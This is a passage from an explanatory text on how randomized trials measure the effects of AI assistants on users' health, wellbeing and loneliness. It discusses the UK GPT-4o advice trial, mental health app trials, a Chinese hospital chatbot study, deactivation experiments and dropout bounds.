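One trial could cover most of these questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to learn a job with or without an assistant for several months. They would then test everyone alone, with a working assistant, and with an assistant that makes known errors, and repeat the tests some months later. If the people who learned with AI did worse only when alone, and their work records showed that they rarely worked without an assistant, the shortfall would matter little in practice. If they also missed more of the assistant's errors, even people who accept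 the calculator comparison would have to count the missing skill as a harm.

No test can show whether a skill is worth having for its own sake. On an objective-list theory of wellbeing, Joan may be worse off because she no longer understands her own quotes, even if they are all correct. On a desire theory, whether she is worse off depends on whether she wants to understand them.

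## Personal advice and health: following users for weeks and months

Researchers can test what someone has learned minutes after taking the assistant away, but personal advice usually takes longer to help or harm anyone. Suppose Joan asks her assistant about a painful knee. It suggests two exercises, and a visit to a physiotherapist if the pain hasn't eased in a month. Researchers can't tell that day whether the advice helped, because Joan hasn't acted on it yet. They have to contact the same people again weeks or months later.

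### How follow-up works

Researchers run a baseline survey before anyone gets the assistant. Joan rates her knee pain at 6 out of 10 in that survey and at 4 three weeks later. The advice may not have caused the improvement, since people tend to ask for help when a problem is at its worst, and knee pain often gets better on its own, so researchers still need a comparison group.

A randomized trial doesn't need a baseline measurement, but having one makes the estimate more precise because researchers can subtract initial differences between people. They can also check whether the people who later drop out started out in more pain than those who stay.

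Each later round of questions is called a wave. A single wave can mislead if the effect changes over time. Joan's exercises, for example, might hurt for two weeks and help in the second month. But each extra wave costs money and gives people another chance to drop out, so between waves some researchers send a question that people can answer with one tap on their phones.

Researchers also need to know what people did. If the average pain score doesn't change, the exercises may be useless, or people may never have tried them. Asking Joan whether she followed the advice only partly settles this, since she might have booked a physiotherapist without it. It is better to ask both groups how often they exercised and whether they saw a physiotherapist, or to check the clinic's appointment records. Such records don't depend on people's memory or their wish to please the researchers. But organisations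 record only what they have a reason to record, and none of them tracks Joan's knee pain.

### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial of this kind in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about their situation, and completed questionnaires on things such as mood, sleep and anxiety.

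The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine conditions. In eight, people spent 20 minutes discussing their chosen subject with GPT-4o. These eight conditions combined three choices about the model's instructions: whether to stress safety, whether to ask for concrete steps, and whether to include the participant's personal details and survey answers. In the ninth, a control group of roughly 250 people talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

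Everyone repeated the questionnaires immediately afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later, perhaps partly because the last wave paid £18 an hour instead of £12. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions.

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, whose chatbot discussed hobbies but also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Giving the model personal details raised the figure in the advice conditions from 73.6% to 77.7%. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

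These figures don't show how much GPT-4o changed what people did. Some people it told to talk to their manager may have been about to do so anyway, and others may have misremembered or wanted to seem cooperative. Subtracting the control group's 59.5% doesn't fix this, because trying a new board game is a different kind of action from confronting a manager. For example, the researchers could have measured the model's influence on careers by asking everyone who had chosen that subject whether they had since spoken to their manager or applied for a job.

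Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04). Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so any lasting difference between the two kinds of conversation is probably very small.

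To check for harm to individuals, the team counted participants whose depression or anxiety had crossed a clinical threshold or risen by a meaningful amount. About 6 to 8% had, and the rates were very similar in all nine conditions. Without the control group, a reader might have blamed the advice for all of those cases.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't. But the same was true among people who were given advice about a hobby, so the difference may come more from the sort of person who follows things through than from the advice.

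The model gave little dangerous advice. A filter checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. After reviewing the blocked replies, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all the model's replies might have contained harmful advice, and that without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. Ordinary users of GPT-4o didn't have this extra filter, and the trial excluded the long, repeated conversations that have caused most concern.

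### What the hobby conversations can and cannot reveal

After two or three weeks, discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o had done no more for wellbeing than chatting with it about something pleasant. The trial is a good test of this difference because both groups talked to the same model for 20 minutes.

Wellbeing in both groups was roughly back at its starting level by follow-up, but the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve" people's wellbeing, which is a stronger claim than this design supports. The abstract claims only that advice had no additional benefit over casual conversation. The trial also had no group that took its problems to a friend or a doctor.

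The broad wellbeing score could also have missed benefits. If a participant's knee stops hurting, their answers about loneliness and job satisfaction will barely change, and advice about work could take months to lead to a better job. Participants could instead have described and rated one problem at the start, then rated it again at follow-up. Everyone chose a subject before the random assignment, so the people assigned to discuss hobbies could have done the same.

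### Six months with an app in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much longer trial, which found a clear benefit from Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI agent with a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises. The app draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood.

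The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half, chosen at random, got free access immediately, and the others got it after six months. Surveys followed at one, two and six months, with completion rates of 95%, 94% and 82%. Every week the researchers also asked the women on WhatsApp to choose a happy, neutral or sad face.

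Access to the app improved a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing by 0.29 SD on average. Half of the women with access had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe symptoms also became less common, so there is no sign that the app made a group of women much worse despite the average improvement. Economists and mental health specialists who predicted the result expected less than half this effect.

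Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night. They missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, a 16% reduction that amounts to about one day every three months. They were also 35% more likely to have seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or other therapist in the previous month.

The women reported all these outcomes themselves, and people given a free app may feel they should report good news. To check for this, the researchers told a random subset of participants what the study expected to find, which didn't increase the reported benefit. Women with the app also reported better moods in reply to the weekly messages, though they were 9 percentage points less likely to answer them.

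### How benefits could outlast use

The app's logs show that most women soon stopped using it. In the first week, 82% of those offered the app opened it at least once. The table shows later use.

| Time since access began | Opened the app that week | Gain in mental health | Increase in share seeing a therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | about 0.30 SD | 3 points |
| 2 months | 36% | about 0.30 SD | 5 points |
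| 6 months | 10% | about 0.25 SD | 8 points |

Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on and could then keep them up without the app. Women with access did report more frequent use of techniques such as breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and writing about their feelings. Better sleep and other healthy behaviours statistically account for a third to a half of the mental health gain, but this is only suggestive, because people also sleep better when they feel less anxious.

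A second randomization provides firmer evidence. After three months, half of the women who had the app kept full access, while the others kept only the mood diary. The extension added 68 minutes of use, for a total of about four hours per woman over the six months, but did not further improve mental health, sleep or behaviour. This result doesn't show how much use the women needed in the first three months.

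Therapy may also have contributed to the lasting gain, but it probably explains only a small part of it. The reviews that Angelucci and colleagues cite put the benefit of psychotherapy at 0.2 to 0.6 SD. Even if the extra 8% of women who were seeing a therapist at six months each gained 0.6 SD, they would raise the group's average by only about 0.05 SD, a fifth of the gain at that point.

The increase in therapy occurred mainly among women with moderate or severe distress. The researchers suggest that the app made these women's symptoms manageable enough for them to seek help. Some of the difference could also come from women in the comparison group putting off therapy because they knew they would soon get a free app.

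Companies and funders often judge such products by how many people keep using them. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots gave a reason to doubt that returning users are benefiting, and the Mexican trial suggests that people who stop using a product may already have benefited from it.

### Setting the benefits against the costs

Mindsurf costs institutions about $1 per user per month, or $6 for the six months. Angelucci and colleagues set two benefits against this:

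- Missed work: 0.078 days a week × 26 weeks × a minimum wage of $17.23 a day = $35.
- Depression: a 12-point reduction in moderate or worse depression × half a year × 0.396 × $100,000 = $2,376.

The figure 0.396 is a standard estimate of the fraction of a healthy year lost to moderate depression, and $100,000 is the value the researchers place on a full healthy year. The total benefits are about 400 times the cost, or 65 times if the cost includes an expected $31 per woman for the additional therapy.

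Nearly all of the benefit depends on valuing a healthy year at $100,000. The same calculation values a day's work at $17.23, or only about $6,300 for a year without a day off. If a healthy year were worth $10,000, the total benefit would be $273, or seven times the cost including therapy. The calculation also leaves out the women's time. Four hours at the minimum wage are worth about $9, which is more than the app costs. Even so, the app looks worth its price unless the survey answers greatly exaggerate its effects.

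### Waiting lists and company ties

The Mexican comparison group was in effect on a waiting list, a common design in this field because everyone eventually gets the product. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* used a waiting list to test Therabot with 210 adults and found that the chatbot's users had fewer symptoms. This design measures what a product adds to whatever people do while they wait, but it can't separate the effect of the product's content from the effect of the attention and hope that come with any new treatment. Waiting may also discourage people or lead them to postpone other help. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier reviews often combined trials with different comparison conditions.

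In a trial in Israel, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai's users were 2.15 points better off afterwards than the waiting list (95% interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 2.17 points better off than the therapy group. They also had less depression than the waiting list and greater wellbeing than either group. According to ConsultantLive, a medical news site, 57.9% of the clinically anxious students who used Kai no longer met the threshold afterwards, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list.

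A second paper by the team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports the averages behind such differences for 977 students, apparently from the same trial.

| Average anxiety score (0 to 21) | Start | After 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

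Kai's users improved by 0.9 points while the waiting list got worse by 1.2, so more than half of the gap comes from the decline among students who didn't have Kai. The effect may still be real, because the trial took place during a period of national stress and Kai may have protected its users from a similar decline. Disappointment at having to wait is a less likely explanation, because students in group therapy weren't waiting for treatment and their anxiety rose just as much. The group sessions had about 20 people each and had no detectable effect on anxiety, so the result is weak evidence about good group therapy.

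The last column is less reliable because only 64% of the students answered the final survey. The team calls the trial pre-registered, but its registration is dated May 12, 2025, a month after data collection began.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the platform. To limit the influence of such ties, a research assistant with no link to the company randomly assigned the students to groups, and the analysts didn't know which group was which. However, the students knew which group they were in, and they reported every outcome themselves.

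The benefits were smaller in the trial of another app, Flourish, whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial in which about half of 486 US undergraduates got the app and the rest waited. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 SD, and slightly better results for loneliness, belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress showed no detectable change. Most of these students weren't ill to begin with, so they had less room to improve than the women in Mexico.

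Six of the 12 main outcomes in the Flourish trial were statistically significant at the 5% level, though none by much. If the app had no effect, fewer than one of the 12 would be significant on average, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the outcomes overlap, and a student who feels cheerful may answer several questionnaires more positively.

Students also reported how often they used the app, and the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives an average of 3.5 days a week, but its averages for each two-week period add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or 2.7 days a week.

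Two of the six Flourish researchers work for the company and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflict of interest, and the team has published its data and code. Angelucci and colleagues declared no financial ties, so a financial stake in the product can't explain their larger effect. Commercial interests could also favour a finding of no benefit. Two of the ten researchers in the UK trial worked at Limbic AI, which makes specialised mental health tools, and the trial found no lasting advantage in taking personal problems to a general chatbot.

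### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Hospital records can show what happens after advice without relying on anyone's memory. *Directional AI Advice* reports a trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital sent a randomly chosen half of them a link to a health chatbot. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients opened the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they were sent a link.

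Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. The share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the link changed nothing for patients who ignored it, the prescription rate fell by about 27 points among those who used the chatbot (4.6 ÷ 0.17). That effect is surprisingly large, given that the typical conversation was a single question and answer. Another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the figure.

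The direction of the changes fits the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without warning 94.5% of the time. Six widely used models showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them the same patients' questions. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test.

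They also looked at the same patients' records from October to December. By then the difference in prescribing had disappeared. Visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though the evidence for this is weak.

The researchers rightly decline to say whether patients were better off overall. When the chatbot prompts a patient to question an antibiotic and she goes without it, the records show one fewer prescription, whether she had a cold and didn't need the drug or had pneumonia and did. An additional test might catch a disease early or only add cost, though total spending didn't change significantly. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that could be because they recovered, gave up or went elsewhere.

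Researchers would need information about patients' health to settle the question. Independent doctors could review a random sample of visits and judge whether each prescription and test was appropriate, and researchers could call patients a month later to ask whether their symptoms had gone.

### Comparing answers with records

The Chinese trial also surveyed patients. Of those with access to the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with about 90% of those without it. But the hospital's records show no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors had ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so respondents may not have been typical, or patients' stated intentions may be a poor predictor of what they do.

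Intentions and actions may also differ in the mental health trials. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, while the women in Mexico reported seeing therapists more often. Alternatively, the two products may have had opposite effects. But a reported visit is stronger evidence than a stated intention, and a clinic's record of the visit would be stronger still.

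In the Chinese survey, 84% of the users who answered called the chatbot very helpful, but this rating does not show how prescribing and testing changed.

Hospital records can show antibiotic use, but only people themselves can report pain, loneliness or dread of the next day at work. In a randomized trial, errors in these answers cancel out if both groups make them equally, but they bias the comparison if having the assistant changes how people answer. The best check is to link surveys to records, with participants' permission. In the Mexican trial, employers' attendance records could have confirmed the drop in missed work, at least for women with formal jobs.

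### Purpose-built tools and general assistants

These trials differed in ways that favoured the specialised app over the general assistant, so they don't show that only specialised apps help. The UK participants were ordinary adults who had one 20-minute conversation, while the Mexican women were distressed and could use their app for months. The UK control group also talked to a chatbot, and the Mexican control group had none. If chatting with a chatbot about hobbies for several months would have improved the Mexican women's mental health by 0.2 SD, Mindsurf's measured benefit over a control group that did so would have been only about 0.1 SD.

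The underlying model may not be the important difference either, because Flourish and the UK trial used much the same technology. The Flourish chatbot ran on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Flourish adds written exercises, reminders and weekly summaries. Kai also has licensed clinicians who review conversations that suggest acute distress and can contact the user. Any of these additions, or weeks of regular use, could explain a benefit.

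A well-designed app may help people in distress more than a general assistant does, because it can take them through exercises that have long worked in human therapy. A general assistant mostly responds to whatever users bring up, and they may leave out important facts, as people given medical scenarios did in the trial by Bean and colleagues. But people already use general assistants for other purposes, and a less effective tool that they consult when they need help could do more good than an app they never download.

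A direct test would randomly assign distressed people to a purpose-built app, an ordinary assistant or their usual sources of help for several months. The two AI groups would need the same encouragement to use their products, because reminders alone could produce a difference. Researchers could also give some people the app's exercises without its AI agent. None of these trials had such a group, so even the Mexican result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI.

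## Experiments that pay users to stop

Angelucci and colleagues could offer Mindsurf to women who had never used it. Researchers testing ChatGPT can't easily do the same, because most people who want an assistant already have one. They can instead recruit existing users and pay a randomly chosen group to stop. Economists call this a deactivation experiment, because participants in social media studies have their accounts switched off.

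If people who stop become happier than those who carry on, using the product was making them less happy than whatever they did instead. The method can also be used to study people who already use the product regularly. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Dora Zhao, who led the ChatGPT trial discussed above, gave this as a reason for choosing it. Many earlier experiments had introduced people to AI, and her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

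### The Facebook studies

The model for this kind of trial is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their wellbeing improved and their political views became less polarized, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook less and valued it less than before.

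*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger pair of experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both products. The experiments enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the product and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The other 73%, the control group, could earn $25 by staying off it for only the first week.

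Because the control group quit too, everyone knew they were in a study of quitting and went through the process of deactivating an account. People in the control group therefore had less reason to drop out or to answer differently because they had guessed what the researchers expected. However, this design measures only the effect of the five additional weeks.

The researchers asked how often people felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and combined the answers into one score. Leaving Facebook improved the score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result no longer met their threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. On average, the changes are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

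Some participants let the researchers track their phone use. Among them, people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The experiments therefore mostly compare using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, and provide less evidence about spending that time offline.

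Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects without the random assignment, by comparing heavy users with light users and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the opposite sign to the experimental result, which is a good argument for running experiments that pay people to stop.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues applied this design to AI assistants between May and July 2026 and published the results in November. Their 625 US participants used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and browsed mostly in Chrome. All had said they would go without AI for $40 a week. The researchers grouped them by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned people within each group to stop using AI for 14 days (306 people) or one day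 (319). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during the assigned break.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants answered one survey before the break, four during the two-week break, and one two weeks after it ended. On 11 days they also reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had socialized and worked.

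The table shows the difference between the 14-day group and the one-day group, after accounting for where each group started.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | −0.16 SD |
| In-person contact | +0.18 SD | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Not measured |
| Emotional state | No significant change | No significant change |
| General wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |
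| Time spent working | No significant change | Not measured |
| Feeling competent | No significant change | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant change | +0.18 SD |

The longer break reduced loneliness by an estimated 0.10 SD (p = 0.03). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the benefit could be tiny or about twice the estimate. At follow-up, the estimate was 0.16 SD, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD. The two intervals overlap so much that the higher estimate is no evidence that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

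When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to someone for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. These answers are consistent with the daily reports, in which the gap in social contact between the groups widened over the two weeks.

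The team also tested whether extra socializing after one week explained lower loneliness at the end, and found a link. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the team didn't randomly assign people to socialize. For example, a participant whose old friend moved back to town in the first week would have socialized more and felt less lonely with or without ChatGPT.

OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants. Zhao and colleagues report that they decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money, and that the company had no part in the design or analysis. The result is also a little easier to trust because it is awkward for OpenAI.

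### People who wouldn't stop for $40

The trial doesn't directly measure the effect on users who would refuse $40 a week to stop using AI, such as a translator who can't meet her deadlines without an assistant. As in METR's follow-up, the people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to be missing, so the trial can't measure how AI affects its users as a whole.

A small opposite effect among users who would decline the offer could cancel out the result. Suppose 37% of regular users would accept it, roughly the share in the team's screening survey, and a break makes them less lonely by 0.10 SD. If a break made the other 63% lonelier by 0.06 SD, the average effect across all users would be about zero.

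It isn't obvious that it would, though. The translator refuses because of her work, and if she lost her assistant she might ring colleagues about difficult phrases and end up less lonely. Excluding her hides the harm quitting would do to her work, but it may also hide a social benefit.

The Facebook experiments had a similar problem. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiments, mostly because few people click on invitations to research. Allcott and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled under-represented users in characteristics such as race, education and political party. Weighting can't adjust for differences the researchers didn't record, and the sample can't include anyone who would refuse the payment.

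Higher offers would bring in some of the users who turn down lower ones. Researchers could randomly offer $40 a week to some people and $200 to others, then see whether a break affects the second group differently. If it did, the likely reason would be the additional people the higher offer attracted.

### Bounds for unequal dropout

In the 14-day group, 85.9% of people completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. In their main analysis, the researchers assume that the answers they had were enough to account for the dropouts. Another method gives the best and worst cases consistent with the answers people gave, without guessing the missing ones.

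Lee (2008) developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study a US job training programme. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the training may have affected who had one. Comparing the wages of trained and untrained workers could therefore mislead, even though the training was assigned at random.

Suppose ten people take a long break from AI and ten take a short one. All ten in the long-break group answer the final survey, and their loneliness scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 8, which average 4. Only eight people in the short-break group answer, and their scores average 4.25. The long break seems to have lowered loneliness by 0.25 points.

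But two of the ten would have dropped out if they had been in the other group, and nobody knows which two. To make the groups comparable, the researcher removes two people from the fuller group in the two most extreme ways:

- Without the two loneliest people, the long-break group averages 3, so the break lowered loneliness by 1.25 points.
- Without the two least lonely people, it averages 4.5, so the break raised loneliness by 0.25 points.

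Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would answer whichever group they were in lies between these bounds. Here, we can't tell from the answers whether the break helped.

In the ChatGPT trial, the share to remove is (85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9, or 13.5% of those who finished in the 14-day group, about 36 of 263 people. The researchers' published figures allow a rough estimate of the bounds, taking the effect in the final survey to be −0.10 SD. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, cutting 13.5% from one end moves the average by about 0.25 SD, so the bounds run from −0.35 to +0.15 SD.

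Using each person's change in loneliness since the start narrows the bounds, because people differ less in how much they change than in how lonely they are. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the bounds run from about −0.26 to +0.06 SD. They would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is unlikely for a loneliness questionnaire.

The break may still have reduced loneliness. The worst case requires the 36 extra finishers to be exactly the people whose loneliness fell most, and nothing suggests that they were. But random assignment alone isn't enough to establish that the break reduced loneliness. That also requires a plausible assumption about who dropped out, such as the one the researchers made.

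Bounds also require an assumption, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* calls the key one. Being assigned to one group instead of the other must change everyone's chance of answering in the same direction, if it changes it at all. The $80 bonus probably kept many people in the 14-day group, but someone with a big deadline might have finished the study if asked to go one day without AI and quit if asked to go 14.

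In the Facebook experiments, the deactivation groups were only about two percentage points more likely to finish, so the researchers had to remove very few people from the analysis. Even in the worst case, leaving Facebook improved the combined emotional score. The gap was ten points at the ChatGPT trial's follow-up, which 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered, so the larger effect on loneliness there is no more reliable than the first.

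### Getting round the block

Meta could switch off accounts itself, and the share of people using Facebook or Instagram on a given day fell from about 90% to between 15% and 20%. No single company can do this for every AI assistant, and the extension in the ChatGPT trial blocked websites only in Chrome, so participants could still open an assistant in another browser or on a phone.

Zhao and colleagues closed part of this gap by having the extension read each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers every device where the account is used. The list wouldn't show a chat with Claude on a phone, or with ChatGPT under a second account. The team relied on participants to report such chats themselves, and anyone in the 14-day group who did so risked losing an $80 bonus.

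Of the people who finished, 81% in the 14-day group and 92% in the one-day group had no known violation. Secret use would usually make the groups more alike and shrink the estimated effect, so it is unlikely to have created the result. If the 19% of the 14-day group with a known violation got no benefit, the effect on the rest would be about 0.12 SD instead of 0.10.

### Knowing what the study is about

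Participants know that they are giving up AI for two weeks. Someone who believes that a break from technology is healthy may feel less lonely because she expects to, or may report what she thinks the researchers hope to hear. The control group's one-day break is meant to reduce this effect, but by the fifth day participants in both groups know whether their break is over.

Participants didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they had simply wanted to please the researchers. But the study asked them day after day how many people they had met and how long they had socialized, so they could easily have worked out that it was about their social lives.

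The follow-up gives another reason to be careful with self-reports. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, by 0.43 SD. Among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The usage data are noisy and leave out other assistants, so they don't prove that people exaggerated. Socializing is worth checking in a similar way, for example by asking participants to share call records.

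### The change of statistical model

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan to compare the groups' scores in the final survey, adjusting for where people started:

final loneliness = a + b × (1 for the 14-day group, 0 for the one-day group) + c × initial loneliness

Here b is the effect of the longer break. In the published analysis, the researchers instead used every survey from the two weeks and compared how far each group's average moved from its starting point. This estimates the effect over the whole two weeks, while the registered analysis estimates the effect at the end. The researchers also added demographic characteristics to the model.

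The change is defensible because using more surveys reduces noise and includes the earlier answers of people who dropped out before the end. But a team that can choose its model after seeing the data may, even without meaning to, choose one that gives a clearer result, which registration is supposed to prevent.

Zhao and colleagues disclosed the change and made two checks. A version of the registered model, weighted to adjust for dropout, gave an effect of similar size in the same direction, and leaving out the demographic characteristics made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that the new model alone created the effect. But an estimate of the same size can still miss significance if it is less precise, and the p-value for loneliness, 0.028, was already close to the usual limit of 0.05. The simplest correction for the team's two registered predictions would double it to 0.056.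 Researchers often skip that correction for separately registered predictions, as this team did, but a result that depends on such choices needs a replication.

### Losing an assistant and never having had one

As Joan's tax letter showed, a user can lose more time by giving up an assistant than she gained by adopting it, so even a perfect deactivation experiment can overstate how much the assistant helped her. The table also includes loneliness, with invented figures for three versions of the same month.

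| | Never had an assistant | Has the assistant | Gives it up for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hours a week | 20 | 23 | 17 |
| Lonely evenings in a fortnight | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Since Joan got her assistant, the firm has begun promising quotes within a day, and she has stopped updating her old price list. If she gives the assistant up, she therefore loses six free hours a week, twice as many as she gained by getting it.

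The error goes the other way for loneliness. Joan starts ringing her sister for recipes again and has one fewer lonely evening. But the site foreman, whom she used to ask about prices over lunch, now eats with somebody else. The assistant caused two lonely evenings and the break removes only one, so the experiment would find half the harm.

The experiment could also overestimate the effect of giving up an assistant. If Joan tells her friends that she has given up AI for a study and they invite her round to hear about it, she might have only two lonely evenings that fortnight because she was in the study, not because she had no assistant.

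Researchers can roughly compare the effects of gaining access to Facebook and leaving it. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used Facebook's gradual spread to US colleges in 2004 and 2005. Gaining access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, while leaving Facebook in 2020 improved users' emotional state by 0.060 SD. Both results suggest that Facebook did some harm, but early Facebook had no news feed and far fewer users, so researchers can infer little about habit from the difference in size.

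An experiment reported by Fortune (2026) allows a similar but looser comparison for AI. People who discussed their personal stories with chatbots for a month enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than a comparison group, and they ate more meals alone. Adding chatbot conversations increased loneliness and removing assistants reduced it, as one would expect if AI displaces some human contact. But the added conversations were personal, whereas most participants in the ChatGPT trial gave up help with everyday tasks.

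The ChatGPT trial contains one hint that adaptation matters. People who had held an account for longer became less lonely during the break than newer users did. The amount of time people normally spent on AI each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early users may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as the kind of job they have.

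A longer break with repeated measurements could show the loss from stopping shrink over time. If Joan rebuilt her price list, her free hours might climb from 17 towards 20 over a couple of months. Some changes wouldn't reverse however long she waited, because she can't make the firm withdraw its promise or get the foreman's lunch hour back.

The deactivation experiment still measures the right thing for a current user thinking of taking a break. It is a less reliable guide for a school deciding whether to give assistants to children who have never had one.

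### Work, income and learning

Surprisingly, people who stopped using ChatGPT didn't work longer hours. *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*, in the Jerusalem Post, rightly notes that the study didn't establish whether the amount or quality of their work changed. Joan could work her usual 40 hours during the break but send out 20 quotes instead of 30, or send out 30 with more mistakes.

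If she knows she will have her assistant back on the fifteenth day, she could also leave the three hardest quotes until then. Her hours and her completed quotes might look almost normal for two weeks while the backlog grew. The follow-up survey could have detected this, but it repeated only the questions about wellbeing and AI use.

Two weeks is also too short to learn much about how an assistant affects income. A salaried employee gets the same pay with or without an assistant during those two weeks, and a freelancer who delivers late may not lose the client until the next month. Researchers could follow invoices or payroll records for a year, but a two-week break would probably change them very little.

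The questionnaire measures whether people feel capable and free to choose, so the increases in competence and autonomy at the follow-up aren't evidence of learning. Someone who has coped without AI for two weeks may well feel more capable. To find out whether people became more capable, researchers would need to give both groups the same task without AI before and after the break.

Output and skill would be easier to add to such a trial than income. Participants could submit samples of their ordinary work from before, during and after the break, to be graded by judges who didn't know when each was produced. It is worth measuring both benefits and harms, because the first Facebook study found that the same people became happier and less well informed. The ChatGPT trial measured people's social lives in detail, where an assistant might do harm, but included very little about the tasks for which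 84% of its participants mainly used one.

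## Effects on people outside the trial

In the ChatGPT trial, people who stopped using AI saw more of their friends and relatives. Those friends and relatives presumably had more company too, but the trial surveyed only its participants. Most trials of assistants rely on what statisticians call "no interference", the assumption that a person's outcome doesn't depend on who else has the assistant. This is reasonable in a trial of exercises for a sore knee, but it fails when people compete with each other or share what they learn.

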